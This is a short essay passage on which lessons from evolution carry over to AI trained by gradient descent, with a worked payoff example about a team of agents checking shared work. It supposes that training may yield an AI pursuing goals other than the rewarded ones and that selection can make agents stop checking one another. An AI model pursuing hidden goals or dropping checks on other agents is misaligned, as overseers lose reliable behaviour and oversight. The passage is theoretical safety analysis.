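Different inferences from evolution therefore need different evidence. Human evolution shows that a process can reward results and still produce a system that pursues something else. This doesn't depend on reproduction, so it could also happen with gradient descent, though we can't infer from the human case how often it will. Inferences about free riding or selfishness usually depend on some individuals reproducing more than others, which doesn't happen in gradient descent on a single network.

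The formula for the watching animals shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer runs a team of many AI agents, and each agent's score is 1 + 3m − x, where x is the effort it puts into checking shared work and m is the team's average effort. If the developer repeatedly replaces low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, checking will disappear and the average score will fall from 3 to 1. Suppose instead that all the agents share one set of parameters, and the developer uses gradient descent to raise their average score. Then m equals x and the average score is 1 + 2x, so training will increase checking.
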